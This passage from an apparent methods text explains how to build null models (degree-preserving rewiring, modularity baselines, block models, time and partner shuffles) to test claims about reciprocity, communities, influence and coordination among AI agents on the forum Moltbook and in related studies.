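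Instructions can directly change a reply graph's reciprocity. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook's recurring checklist did not tell agents to look for replies to their own posts until about 1 March, when a new version made answering them the first priority. Low reciprocity before March may therefore reflect the missing instruction, and a later rise could reflect the new one. In the few days of data after the update, the share of threads in which the author took part barely changed, from 13.1% to 12.7%.

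An agent's answer to a reply is often a sign of influence but not of coordination, because two agents can repeatedly thank each other for their insights without carrying out any shared task.

### Stricter null models

To account for boards and timing, the analyst can label each reply with its board and a time window, such as the hour in which it appeared, and swap the targets of two replies only if their labels match. The analyst then rebuilds the graph and computes the statistic as before. Each agent still sends and receives the same number of replies on each board in each time window, so the null model keeps the reciprocity that arises because the same agents are on the same board at the same time.

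*Physical co-presence of workers is linked with the evolution of interfirm networks* (2026) applied a simpler version of this method to companies, rewiring each year's network of transactions separately, 100 times. In one of its models for 2020, the estimated association between workers' chances of meeting and their firms' transactions was 0.020 in the real network and 0.0054 on average in the rewired ones. A little over a quarter of the association remained when the trading partners were random.

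If boards are the only concern, a *degree-corrected stochastic block model* is another option. *Scaling laws in empirical networks* (2026) uses it to generate graphs that keep the nodes' degrees and the number of links between each pair of groups. Treating each agent's main board as its group would give a null model that accounts for boards.

Randomising replies only within narrow time windows can hide reciprocity. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) reports that 9.42% of Moltbook comments received a reply within five minutes and 9.82% within an hour, so most exchanges that happen at all are over quickly. Suppose the only replies on a quiet board in one hour are A → B and B → A. Swapping their targets would create two self-replies, so the exchange survives every randomisation. If many exchanges are like this, the null model will contain the reciprocity it is meant to test. The analyst should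 report how many replies changed targets and try several window lengths.

An even stricter null model limits each reply to posts that the agent could have seen. For every reply, the analyst reconstructs the agent's feed at that moment and draws a new target from it at random. If A's feed showed 25 posts and B had written five of them, A would reply to B 20% of the time by chance. The draw can also give more weight to posts near the top, since agents may read only the first few.

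Limiting the randomised replies to posts each agent could have seen requires records of what the site displayed, which a list of posts and comments does not contain. The *MoltGraph* data set (2026) combines Moltbook's posts and comments with repeated snapshots of what was visible, but snapshots cannot show which posts an agent opened. The analyst also has to decide whether to include notifications. An agent that looks only at replies to its own posts has very few possible targets, so a null model that includes notifications will treat much of its reciprocity as expected.

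Analysts can also model the replies one at a time. *Introduction to Relational Event Modelling* (2026) describes models that estimate how the rate of messages from one participant to another depends on the sender's past activity, the receiver's popularity and earlier messages in each direction. The reciprocity estimate compares receivers who have written to the sender with those who have not, holding activity and popularity fixed. A positive estimate for Moltbook since March could still mean only that agents follow the instruction to answer replies.

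## Testing whether communities in the graph are real

Claims that agents have formed factions, teams or rings often rest on a program that divides a graph into groups. Holtz, for example, reports that Moltbook's reply graph has 14 communities. But such a program will return groups for almost any graph, even one with random links.

### What the algorithm looks for

Analysts usually ignore the direction of the arrows and score a division into groups by its *modularity*:

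Q = Σ [ l_s / L − (d_s / 2L)² ]

Here L is the number of links in the graph, l_s is the number of links inside group s, and d_s is the sum of its members' degrees. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the group. The second is the share we would expect to fall there if every agent kept its degree but its links went to random partners.

Suppose six agents form two trios. Each agent has a link to the other two in its trio, and one more link joins the trios. There are seven links, three inside each trio, and each trio's degrees add up to 7. The modularity of this division is 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²], or about 0.36. If all six agents are in one group, the modularity is 1 − 1 = 0.

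Analysts can't try every division of a large graph, so they use shortcuts. Holtz used the Louvain algorithm, which starts with every agent in its own group. It moves agents one at a time into whichever neighbouring group raises Q the most. When no move raises Q, it treats each group as a single node and repeats the process, until Q stops rising. The algorithm doesn't test whether the graph has real groups.

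*Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) shows how high modularity can be in a random graph with no real communities. In one example, the graph has 200 nodes and each pair has a 2% chance of a link. If we divide the nodes into seven equal groups at random, each group contains about eight links. But there is typically some division in which each group contains about 36, which gives a modularity of about 0.49.

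This happens because the algorithm searches a huge number of possible divisions and keeps the best, although any particular division is very unlikely to have so many links within its groups. The noon example had a mild form of this problem, since a cluster at any of five times would have counted. Guimerà and colleagues conclude that analysts should always compare a graph's modularity with that of random graphs.

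### Fourteen communities on Moltbook

Holtz gives a modularity of 0.303 but no random-graph comparison. A formula from 2006 allows a rough one. According to Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution*, the best division of a random graph has an expected modularity of about

0.97 × (mean of the square roots of the degrees) / (mean degree).

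If all degrees are equal, this simplifies to 0.97 divided by the square root of the mean degree. Holtz's graph has 5,981 agents and 63,246 links, ignoring direction, so the mean degree is 2 × 63,246 / 5,981, or about 21, and the formula gives 0.21. A separate approximation by Guimerà and colleagues gives 0.20. A random graph of this size would therefore reach about two-thirds of Holtz's score.

The degrees on Moltbook are far from equal, which lowers the expected score. If 90% of agents had nine links and the other 10% had 130, the mean degree would still be about 21, but the formula would give 0.18. The formula could also underestimate the score, since Reichardt and Bornholdt found that sparse random graphs score higher than it predicts. It is also unreliable for very busy agents, as the estimate of reciprocity was.

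A safer test uses degree-preserving randomisation and runs Louvain on each rewired graph with the same settings. The algorithm should be the same because the formula describes the best possible division, which Louvain may not find. Hou and Ji compared the real graph with rewired ones, using slightly later data, and found higher modularity in the real graph. Moltbook's reply graph therefore probably has more structure than its degrees explain.

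Modularity scores are easy to misread without such a baseline. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) reports a modularity of 0.352 for a later and much smaller sample of 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments. That is higher than Holtz's figure, but the mean degree is only 4.2, and the formula gives 0.48 for a random graph that sparse. If their program counted each directed link once instead of at both ends, the correct mean degree would be about 8.3 and the formula would give 0.34. Either way, the score is about what a random graph would produce, or lower. Ting and colleagues call the division into communities relatively weak, but the graph may have no real communities.

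A modularity score far above the random baseline does not establish that a graph contains groups. Suppose 6,000 agents join a forum one after another, and each exchanges replies only with the ten who joined just before it and the ten who joined just after. The graph changes gradually from early to late arrivals and has no groups. A formula that Guimerà and colleagues derived for such chains still gives it a modularity of 0.94, compared with about 0.22 for a random graph with the same degrees. The best division has about 33 groups, but moving their boundaries along the chain would barely change the score.

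Something similar could happen on Moltbook, where many agents appear only briefly. In Price and colleagues' data, the median account's first and last recorded actions were 2.48 minutes apart. Agents active at the same time will tend to answer the same posts, so some of the 14 communities could just be agents that arrived together. An analyst could check this by comparing the communities with when their members were active, and by rewiring replies only within short time windows.

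### Why the best split can mislead

Even if the graph has groups, the split with the highest modularity may not be the right one, because many others can score almost as well. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) considers a graph with 20 groups that have similar numbers of links and few links between them. Merging two of these groups lowers modularity by at most 2/20², or 0.005. There are at least 2¹⁹, or 524,288, ways to combine the groups or leave them apart, and many of the resulting splits will have nearly the same modularity.

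Good and colleagues found the same problem in three real networks of chemical reactions in cells. High-scoring divisions differed in which nodes they placed in the largest groups. A statement such as "agents A and B belong to the same faction" could therefore depend on the random seed. The analyst should run the algorithm many times and report how often A and B end up together.

Price and colleagues' analysis of topics on Moltbook produced an extreme example of an arbitrary boundary, though they were clustering texts instead of links. Some 116 posts consisted entirely of lobster emojis, which their language model couldn't process and so represented by identical lists of numbers. The clustering algorithm still divided these posts into two topics, a split that Price and colleagues recognised as an artefact.

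Modularity can also hide small groups, as Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, discovered. Merging groups i and j raises the score whenever the number of links between them is greater than

d_i × d_j / 2L,

the number expected by chance. In a large graph this can be less than one, so a single link is enough to justify a merger.

Good and colleagues illustrate this with 24 groups of five nodes arranged in a ring. Each node is linked to the other four in its group, and one link joins each group to the next. Treating the 24 groups as separate gives a modularity of 0.8674, but merging them in pairs raises it to 0.8712. The algorithm should therefore return 12 groups of ten, even though a drawing of the graph would show 24 groups of five.

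Maximizing modularity can merge separate groups if the degrees in each add up to less than about √(2L), where L is the number of links in the graph (Fortunato, 2009, *Community detection in graphs*). For Holtz's graph this threshold is 356. If a single link joins two rings of 18 agents, and every agent has exchanged replies with all the others in its ring, the degrees in each ring add up to 18 × 17 + 1 = 307. The expected number of links between the rings is 307² / 126,492, or about 0.75, so modularity is higher when they are merged, and an investigator looking for small coordinated teams could miss both.

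One response is to multiply the chance term in the formula by a *resolution parameter*. Values above 1 favour smaller groups. Price and colleagues used 2 because the usual value of 1 gave a few very large communities dominated by m/general. With this setting, they found 56 communities in their graph of comments, with a modularity of 0.299. That score can't be compared with Holtz's 0.303 because the formulas differ.

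The choice of 2 is also hard to justify independently. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues point out in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* that no general principle determines the right value, and they doubt that any single setting can find all the groups when their sizes vary widely. Price and colleagues recommend that future studies try a range of values.

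### When a label matches the groups

Analysts often check a division into communities against a known label for the agents, such as the model each one runs on. Several labels may fit the same graph, so finding mostly model M agents in one community and mostly model N agents in another doesn't establish that agents prefer others running on the same model.

Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, studied three networks of lawyers at one firm, which recorded friendship, working together and giving advice. They grouped the lawyers by each of five attributes in turn and measured how compactly each grouping described the links. They then used a permutation test to check whether each grouping did better than random ones.

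In the advice network, four of the five attributes had p-values of 1% or less. The fifth, the lawyer's law school, had a p-value of 20.5%. An analyst who had tested only one of the four might have concluded that it explained the firm's structure. Peel and colleagues argue that none of the attributes should be treated as the true division. They also note that a low p-value does not mean a strong relationship.

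On an agent forum, communities could match the models that agents run on because agents on model M tend to have owners who write in Japanese, and language determines whom the agents answer. To separate the effect of the model from that of language, the analyst could shuffle the model labels only among agents that write in the same language, as the stricter chat-room test shuffled formats only among agents on the same model.

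### Accepting groups only if they shorten the description

A *stochastic block model* assigns every agent to a group and assumes that the chance of a link between two agents depends only on their groups. The analyst then checks whether the graph takes fewer bits to describe with the groups than without them, counting the bits needed to describe the groups themselves.

A graph with 20 agents has 190 possible pairs. If it has 40 links, specifying which pairs are linked takes log₂ of the number of ways to choose 40 pairs from 190, or about 137 bits. Suppose the agents form two groups of ten, with 16 links inside one group, 17 inside the other and seven between them. Choosing 16 of 45 pairs, 17 of 45 and seven of 100 takes only about 113 bits.

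The groups seem to save 24 bits. But the description must also include which group each agent belongs to, which takes 20 bits, and how the 40 links divide into the three categories, which takes about 10. The total is 143 bits, more than the 137 needed without groups, so the analyst rejects the division. Its modularity of 0.32 is also below the 0.35 that Guimerà and colleagues' approximation gives for a random graph of this size.

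If 18 links fell inside one group, 19 inside the other and only three between them, the links would take about 99 bits and the whole description about 129, so the groups would be worth including. Software for real graphs applies the same principle with more refined codes and searches over the number of groups. Adding groups can always fit the links more closely, but the bits needed to describe the groups limit how many the method accepts.

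### The argument over modularity

Peixoto (2021) argues that analysts should generally avoid modularity when they want to draw conclusions about how a network formed. Maximizing modularity can find groups in random graphs and merge real groups in large networks. Comparing the score with those of random graphs does not solve this, because the comparison tests the graph as a whole, not each group. Suppose 50 agents all reply to one another, while several thousand others choose partners at random. The score may be significantly high because of the 50, but the algorithm will divide the other agents into communities too.

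People who use modularity can defend it as a way to describe a graph. Holtz calls his study descriptive, and a rough division may be good enough for drawing a map or choosing which posts to read. To check whether a use is only descriptive, Peixoto asks whether the conclusion would change if the analyst learned that the links were random. A map could still be useful, but a claim that agents had formed factions would not hold, so that claim needs a method that can report that there are no groups.

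*Tolerating the Community Detection Resolution Limit with Edge Weighting* (2009) gives links different weights so that modularity can detect smaller groups and is less likely to merge them. Testing whether the groups are real still requires a separate comparison with a random graph.

Maximising modularity is equivalent to fitting a block model only if the block model is of a restricted kind and has suitable settings. The equivalence also leaves out the amount of information needed to describe the groups, and without counting that, the method can find too many. Peixoto therefore regards this more technical defence of maximising modularity as a half-truth.

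There is also a general argument for tolerance, based on Peel and colleagues' proof that every community-detection method is equally accurate when averaged over all possible problems. But this average includes every possible pairing of a graph with a set of "true" groups, and in most of these the groups have nothing to do with the links. Peel and colleagues themselves say that one method can be better than another for a particular class of problems.

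Block models also have weaknesses. In a network of friendships among 34 members of a karate club that split into two factions, the simplest block model fits best when it separates leaders from followers. A version that allows for members' unequal numbers of links comes closer to the factions. On Moltbook, the simple version might just separate busy agents from quiet ones. And a block model would probably divide the chain of 6,000 agents into groups, because groups describe a chain better than a single random network does. For a claim about coordination, a block model that allows for unequal numbers of links is still the better choice, since it can at least return a result of no groups. Any groups it does find need the same checks against boards, languages and times of activity.

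### Groups created by shared boards and texts

All of this assumes that the links record interactions. Many studies instead link agents that did the same thing, such as posting on the same board or using the same text. They start with a table of agents and items and link any two agents that share an item. This method, called *projection*, automatically creates dense groups.

If k agents post on a board, the projection links every pair of them, creating k(k − 1)/2 links. Suppose 1,000 agents each post once, with 50 agents on each of 20 boards. The graph will consist of 20 completely connected groups and have a modularity of 0.95. Fitting a block model would also support these groups. But they would appear even if no agent had read another's posts, because they only reflect which board each agent posted on.

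The effect is large in Price and colleagues' data. Their table contains 10,191 agents, 759 boards and only 12,039 entries, because 88.3% of the agents posted on a single board. The projection turns these entries into about 32 million links, so roughly 62% of all pairs of agents are connected. One board with 8,000 posters would produce 32 million links by itself, and m/general probably accounts for most of the links in the projection.

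To reduce this effect, Price and colleagues divided each board's contribution to a link by one less than its number of posters, then kept the strongest 10% of links. With the resolution parameter at 2, they found 79 communities and a modularity of 0.653, which they interpret as strong community structure. When they instead left out every board with more than 100 members, they got 99 communities among 804 agents and a modularity of 0.90. But small boards whose members rarely post elsewhere would produce such a high score by construction. The weights make m/general less dominant, but a board with five posters still becomes a completely connected group.

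Shared texts have the same effect. The most common message in Holtz's data appeared 2,623 times. If each copy came from a different agent, that message alone would create 3.4 million links in the projection.

The analyst should make random swaps in the original table, so that "agent A posted text x" and "agent B posted text y" become "A posted y" and "B posted x". Each agent still posts the same number of texts, and each text still has the same number of posters, just as Connor and Simberloff's null model kept the totals for species and islands. After producing many such tables, the analyst keeps a link between two agents only if they share more texts than chance would plausibly produce. Rewiring the projected graph is the wrong test because it breaks up the dense groups that each text created, so almost any projection will look highly clustered in comparison.

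As with duplicate messages, the number of pairs makes this last step difficult. Suppose there are 1,000 equally popular texts and each agent posts 20 of them at random. Two agents will share 0.4 texts on average, and only about one pair in 40,000 will share five or more. But 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs, so about 12 pairs will share that many by chance. For Price and colleagues' 52 million pairs, a simple correction for multiple tests would require a p-value of about one in a billion. In practice, an analyst cannot get a p-value that small by counting shuffled tables and has to calculate it from a formula or a fitted model.

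It also helps to run the entire procedure, including the search for groups, on the randomised tables. If the randomised tables regularly produce clusters of ten agents, a cluster of ten in the real data is not surprising.

The test has little power when agents have few items. If about 8,000 agents posted on m/general, that board accounts for roughly two-thirds of the entries in Price and colleagues' table. Two agents that each posted on only one board would both have posted there by chance more than 40% of the time. Since most agents posted on only one board, counting shared boards can reveal almost nothing about them. Shared links or long passages of shared text would be more informative.

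### Finding coordinated accounts

People who look for coordinated accounts on human social media often use projections of this kind. They link accounts that share the same web addresses, hashtags or posts, sometimes only when they do so within a few seconds or minutes of each other. They then discard the weaker links and inspect the dense clusters that remain.

The cut-off for weaker links is often a matter of judgement, which is one reason Mannocci and colleagues' complaint about missing null models matters. A randomised table gives the cut-off a clearer meaning, but it rules out only activity and popularity as explanations for the remaining links. Fans of the same singer or supporters of a campaign that hands out a template have far more posts in common than random accounts do. But an operator who gives every account different words and links, as the one behind Li's four busiest accounts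 may have done, will leave few shared items to find.

Price and colleagues looked at the 100 Moltbook agents with the strongest links in their projection and found a promising candidate for a real community. It was a cluster of 14 accounts that all promoted the cryptocurrency Nano, with names such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot. They posted on the same narrow set of boards, and nearly all of them were connected to one another.

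The projection alone would be weak evidence, since any 14 agents interested in Nano might choose those boards. The similar names make a common operator more likely. The analyst could compare the real table with randomised ones to test whether the accounts share more boards than their activity and the boards' sizes predict. A stricter test could swap entries only among agents that post about cryptocurrency. Even if the accounts shared more boards than expected in both tests, one person might have given all 14 the same list. The analyst would need to look at the order and timing of their posts to find out whether they respond to one another.

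## Shuffling the times and partners in recorded interactions

When two accounts that promote Nano post one after the other, the second may be responding to the first, or both may be following the same schedule. An analyst who cannot rerun the agents can shuffle the recorded times of their actions, or pair each agent with a partner it never met, and then check whether the pattern remains.

### Three ways to shuffle one day of posts

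Suppose that agents A and B share one chat and agents C and D share another. In one day, each posts three times:

| Chat | Agent | Hours in which it posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2, 9, 15 |
| 1 | B | 3, 10, 16 |
| 2 | C | 2, 8, 20 |
| 2 | D | 3, 9, 21 |

B always posts in the hour after A, and D in the hour after C, so there are six quick follow-ups. The number to expect without contact depends on the shuffle:

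| Shuffle | What it keeps | What it destroys | Average follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal out the 12 posting times among the four agents | The hours in which posts appeared | Each agent's own rhythm, and who followed whom | 1.4 |
| Shift each agent's times by a random number of hours, wrapping round at midnight | The gaps between an agent's posts | The agents' timing relative to one another and to the clock | 0.75 |
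| Swap partners, so that A goes with D and C with B | Each agent's exact times | Whatever depends on sharing a chat | 2 |

The swapped pairs have the most follow-ups because A and C both post in hour 2, and B and D both post in hour 3. Perhaps one news item reached A and C, and B and D both wake an hour later. Swapping partners preserves this coincidence, so only four of the six follow-ups need another explanation. Shifting the times removes the coincidence, so we would then treat it as evidence of contact.

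Shuffling times among agents suits the spread of a single action, such as the first use of a phrase, where each agent has only one time. Yahoo's *Identification and Measurement of Social Influence and Correlation*, a patent on detecting influence among users of social sites, describes the procedure. At each time step, the analyst groups the users who have not yet acted by how many of their friends have acted, then counts how many in each group act during that step. A logistic regression uses these counts to estimate a coefficient, α, which measures how steeply the chance of acting rises with the number of friends who have acted. The analyst then shuffles the times among the users who acted, keeps the friendships fixed, and estimates α again.

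Friends with the same tastes may well do the same things, but stable tastes alone give no reason for one to act soon after the other. If α hardly changes when the times are shuffled, influence is an unlikely explanation. On Flickr, a photo-sharing site, friends used similar tags, but the test indicated that influence did not account for the similarity.

For repeated actions, shifting an agent's whole record in time is usually better than shuffling its individual times, because many agents run on timers. Suppose A posts every four hours, six times a day, and B posts an hour after A each time. If B's six posts were shuffled into random hours, all six would fall an hour after A's in only one of 134,596 arrangements. But six of the 24 possible hourly shifts of B's whole record give that same match, so the shift test gives a p-value of 25%, and a longer record would not lower it. This high p-value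 is correct, because two unconnected timers set an hour apart would produce the same pattern.

Shifting can make agents look synchronised when they are only active at the same time of day. Price and colleagues report that 54.8% of Moltbook's posts were made within six hours of the day. Shifting one agent's record by ten hours can move its activity out of this busy period, and the real record will then look synchronised in comparison. Shifting by whole days avoids this, but it only works for agents that stay active for weeks.

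Swapping partners is a standard control in research on human synchrony, which tests whether two people in conversation move or speak in time with each other. Psychologists compare real pairs with pseudo-pairs, made up of people from different conversations. *Distinguishing between Personal Preferences and Social Influence in Online Activity Feeds* (Sharma and Cosley, 2016) applies a similar idea to social networks, comparing a user's actions with those of friends and of non-friends, who do not appear in the user's feed.

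Comparing real pairs with pseudo-pairs requires several chats. Two chats allow only two arrangements of partners, including the real one, so the p-value cannot fall below 50%. Getting below 5% takes at least four chats, which allow 24 arrangements. Swapping partners also does not control for input that reached only one chat, such as a template from its operator. If agents in different chats can read each other's messages elsewhere, the pseudo-pairs will also contain some influence, and the test will underestimate the influence within real pairs.

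### Similar agents that find each other

Partners are often alike before they meet, which sociologists call *homophily*. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian might say yes because Joey's example inspired him. But the two might also have become friends through a love of roller coasters, and the thrill-seeking behind it could lead both of them to jump. Or both might jump because the bridge is collapsing. Holding Joey back would help keep Ian from jumping only if Joey influences him.

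Similar agents can appear to influence each other even when they don't. In a hypothetical forum, half of the agents are cryptocurrency enthusiasts who post about it on 60% of days, while the other half post about it on 10% of days. Each agent follows only agents of its own kind, and none of them ever reads a post. If the agent that B follows posted about cryptocurrency yesterday, it is probably an enthusiast, so B probably is too. B therefore has a 53% chance of posting about cryptocurrency today, compared with 25% if the followed agent did not post about it yesterday. This difference looks like influence because the followed agent's post came first, but it arises only because agents follow others of their own kind.

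Shalizi and Thomas prove that this problem is general. If an unobserved trait affects both whom people link to and what they do, the data cannot show how much people influence each other without strong further assumptions. Controlling for each person's past behaviour does not solve the problem, nor does allowing the trait to change over time.

Time shuffles would give the right answer in the cryptocurrency example, because each agent's chance of posting is the same every day. Shuffling an agent's days would leave the 53% and 25% roughly unchanged. But if the enthusiasts all post when the price of a coin jumps, agents that follow each other will post on the same days, and shuffling will destroy this match just as it would destroy one caused by real influence.

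Yahoo's patent describes a second test, which reverses the direction of every link. If B follows A but A does not follow B, influence should run from A to B, whereas shared tastes should look the same in both directions. This test can fail too. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found a difference between the two directions. This can happen when people who are followed differ systematically from their followers in some trait, and the relation between that trait and behaviour varies with the trait. On an agent forum, popular agents might check the news every 30 minutes and their followers every four hours. The popular agents would then nearly always react first, and their followers would seem to copy them.

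Observing enough of the trait to account for its effect on either the links or the behaviour would solve this problem. For people, *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) considers this generally impossible unless researchers have a high degree of control over data collection. It could be easier for agents, because much of what makes two of them alike is in their model, prompt and memory files. An operator can save these, but Moltbook's public record contains none of them.

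La Fond and Neville point out that a single snapshot of a network cannot separate influence from homophily, so it also helps to know when the similarity arose. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) therefore looked at agents on Chirper.ai, another social network for AI agents, at the time one began following another. Agents were already more similar to those they followed than to random agents, so influence after following cannot explain all of the resemblance, though it may have added to it.

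On Moltbook, agents seem to choose their partners less. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through a post with fewer than ten upvotes by an author the agent had not dealt with before, and attributes these contacts to the feed. Shared exposure is therefore a bigger concern than friendship between similar agents, although an agent may still choose which posts in its feed to answer.

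### Do Moltbook's agents change after feedback or contact?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether Moltbook's agents adapt to one another, using data up to 8 February. (Neither Li is the author of *The Moltbook Illusion*.) To test the effect of upvotes, they split each agent's posts into consecutive windows of, for example, ten. In each window they took the 30% of posts with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest, and averaged the embeddings of each set. They then calculated

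net progress = (change in distance from the low-scoring posts) − (change in distance from the high-scoring posts),

where both changes run from the current window to the next. If an agent's next ten posts are 0.05 closer to its popular posts and 0.04 further from its unpopular ones, its net progress is 0.09.

Li and colleagues shuffled the scores among the posts in each window as a baseline. This keeps every post in its place and removes only the link between a post and its score, so it fits the claim well. The real and shuffled distributions were almost identical, both centred near zero, and they conclude that agents ignore feedback.

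Most agents may have had little feedback to respond to. Price and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for Moltbook's upvotes, where 1 would mean that a single account received them all. In many windows, the "high-scoring" posts probably had only a vote or two more than the others, or were tied with them. The test also includes only agents with at least two full windows, or 20 posts, while the average author in the data wrote 7.5, so it provides little evidence about typical agents.

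To test the effect of contact, Li and colleagues compared up to 20 of an agent's posts from before it commented on someone else's post with up to 20 from after. They measured how similar the agent's posts were to the one it had commented on, and subtracted the average before the comment from the average after. Their baseline replaced the commented-on post with a random one from the same day, which controls for topics that the whole site was discussing. The distributions of this difference for the real and random posts again largely overlapped.

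They call this "interaction without influence", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The test only detects a lasting move towards the topic of one post, so it would miss an agent that learned to disagree or left a task to somebody else. Agents may also have read some of the random posts without commenting on them, in which case the baseline contains influence. The result is still evidence against the idea that a single exchange often changes what a busy agent writes about.

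Two other findings in the study lack a baseline of this kind. Li and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts and found that the most active agents changed least. But averages of more posts are less noisy, so even if no agent changed and each wrote posts scattered around a fixed topic, an agent with 100 posts would appear to drift only about a tenth as much as one with ten. Shuffling the order of each agent's posts would show how much of the measured change is noise.

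Li and colleagues also posted 45 requests for the names of influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comment, and only one received valid recommendations. They take this as a sign that the agents have no shared memory. That is hard to judge without knowing how often posts in general get no comments, and estimates vary widely. In Li and colleagues' own data, 19% of posts got none. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found 65.6% over Moltbook's first month, which is close to the 67% of requests that got none.

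Feng and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about upvotes. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. Among agents with above-median karma (a running total of votes), this share fell from about 60% for those with the most karma to about 35% for those near the median. They infer that agents, especially popular ones, post more after a success.

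A time-shuffled baseline would have changed the interpretation. If an agent has n posts and each is equally likely to be the most popular, the expected share after it is

(n − 1) / 2n.

By chance alone, the share would be 33% for three posts, 45% for ten and nearly 50% for a hundred, so it rises with the number of posts even if votes have no effect. A share of 35% is about what chance would give an agent with three or four posts. Only the excess over 50% among the most popular agents needs explaining. Interest in Moltbook was greatest around its launch, so these agents' most popular posts may simply have come early.

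Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of agents wrote posts less similar to their stated persona after their most popular post than before it. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. They attribute this to social rewards, but in a separate analysis they found that similarity to the persona generally declined over an agent's first week. To isolate the effect of the reward, they could have also split each agent's record at a randomly chosen post and compared the two declines.

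### Do negative posts get negative replies?

Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, shuffled replies instead of an agent's later posts. They used a classifier to label 2.9 million Moltbook posts and 1.5 million comments as negative, neutral or positive, and asked how replies to negative messages compare with replies in general. Shuffling the labels among all replies gives the answer expected if agents paid no attention to the tone of what they were answering:

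| Replies to negative messages | Real data | After shuffling reply labels |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 19.6% |
| Neutral | 53.4% | 53.7% |
| Positive | 17.0% | 26.7% |

Most replies to negative messages are neutral, from which Ben chaabane and colleagues conclude that agents neutralise negativity. But the share of neutral replies is the same after shuffling, so it reflects how often agents write neutral comments about anything. Negative messages receive about 1.5 times as many negative replies as expected under the null model, and fewer positive ones, which suggests that negativity spreads if agents are influencing each other.

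The excess of negative replies may not be due to influence. The shuffle moves labels across the whole site, so it doesn't control for topics, boards or the habits of individual agents. A post about a security breach could draw negative replies from agents that would have written negatively about the breach anyway. Removing the most active 10% of agents cut the share of negative replies from 29.7% to 23.5%, which suggests that a few busy accounts contributed much of the excess. A stricter test would shuffle labels only among replies by the same agent on the same board.

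Another of their shuffles rearranges the days of the comments. This cannot change the three percentages in the table, which depend only on which reply answers which message. They also found that the average tone of posts had a correlation of 0.55 with that of comments on the same day and 0.54 with that of comments on the next day. A permutation test showed no sign that the next-day link was stronger (p = 0.58). This is only weak evidence against contagion, because most replies on Moltbook come within minutes, and an effect that fast would already show up on the same day.

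### A guessing game without messages

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Christoph Riedl studied groups of ten agents that cannot talk to one another. Each agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They do not see one another's guesses or know the size of the group.

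Identical agents usually fail to reach the target sum. If the target is 55 and all ten agents guess 5, the sum is 50, which is too low. If they all then guess 6, the sum is 60, which is too high, and the group goes back and forth between the two. To succeed, some agents have to guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The *plain* prompt explains the game and recommends binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The *persona* prompt adds a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt, which Riedl calls *theory-of-mind*, includes a persona and tells the agent to consider what the others might guess and adjust its own guess to complement theirs. The share of groups that found the target did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

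The agents can influence one another only through the feedback. If agent A raises its guess, the sum may change from too low to too high, and agent B will then lower its guess. Some agents running on Qwen3, one of the other models Riedl tried, reasoned in circles because a guess of 8 had been too low and 9 too high. They didn't see that the other agents had changed their guesses in between. But all ten agents also receive the same feedback, so the null model has to separate agents that complement one another from agents that merely follow the same signal.

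### What synergy measures

Riedl looks for *synergy*, which is information that several sources provide together but not separately. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and we want to know whether the coins match. We learn nothing from seeing one coin, because the other is equally likely to match it or not, but we know the answer once we see both. The two coins therefore provide one bit of synergy about whether they match. *Redundancy* is information that each source provides by itself, as when two clocks show the same time.

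The formulas use mutual information, I(X; Y), the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. One measure, the *practical criterion*, is

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next).

V is the group's error, the sum of the guesses minus the target. Xₖ is agent k's guess minus an equal share of the target. S is positive if the group's present error gives more information about its next error than the total from adding up the information in each agent's guess. Redundancy lowers S because information that ten agents share is counted ten times in that total.

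The other main measure, *emergence capacity*, takes two agents at a time. It divides the information that their present guesses give about both of their next guesses into four parts:

total = unique to i + unique to j + redundant + synergistic.

The group's score is the median of the synergistic part over all 45 pairs. Riedl also measured how well three agents together predict the group's next error (I₃), and how much better they predict it than the best pair among them (G₃).

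A group can have synergy on the practical criterion even if no agent reasons about the others. Suppose three agents guess "high" or "low" by tossing coins, and the sum is too high if at least two guess high. All three then react to the feedback, so the present error determines the next one and gives one bit of information about it. Each agent's guess agrees with the majority 75% of the time, so it gives only 0.19 bits of information about the next error. S is therefore 1 − 3 × 0.19, or about 0.43 bits. This synergy comes entirely from the rule that computes feedback from the sum, so a null model for coordination has to include that rule.

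### What Riedl's shuffles test

Riedl's data for a group form a table with a row for each round and a column for each agent. The *row shuffle* exchanges guesses among the agents within each round. It keeps each round's sum but breaks the link between agents and their guesses, so it tests whether it matters who made which guess.

The paper describes the *column shuffle* in two ways. In the main text, it shifts the agents' series in time, which preserves each agent's own dynamics but disrupts the alignment between agents. In the appendix, it cuts the record into blocks of rounds and rearranges the blocks for all agents *jointly*.

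Shuffling whole rounds and shifting each agent's guesses separately test different things. Suppose agent A guesses 3, 5, 4, 6 and agent B guesses 7, 5, 6, 4, so their guesses add up to 10 in every round. Shuffling whole rounds changes only the order of events, so every sum is still 10. Shifting B's guesses one round later, with the last guess moved to the first round, makes the sums 7, 12, 9 and 12, so the two agents' guesses no longer compensate for each other.

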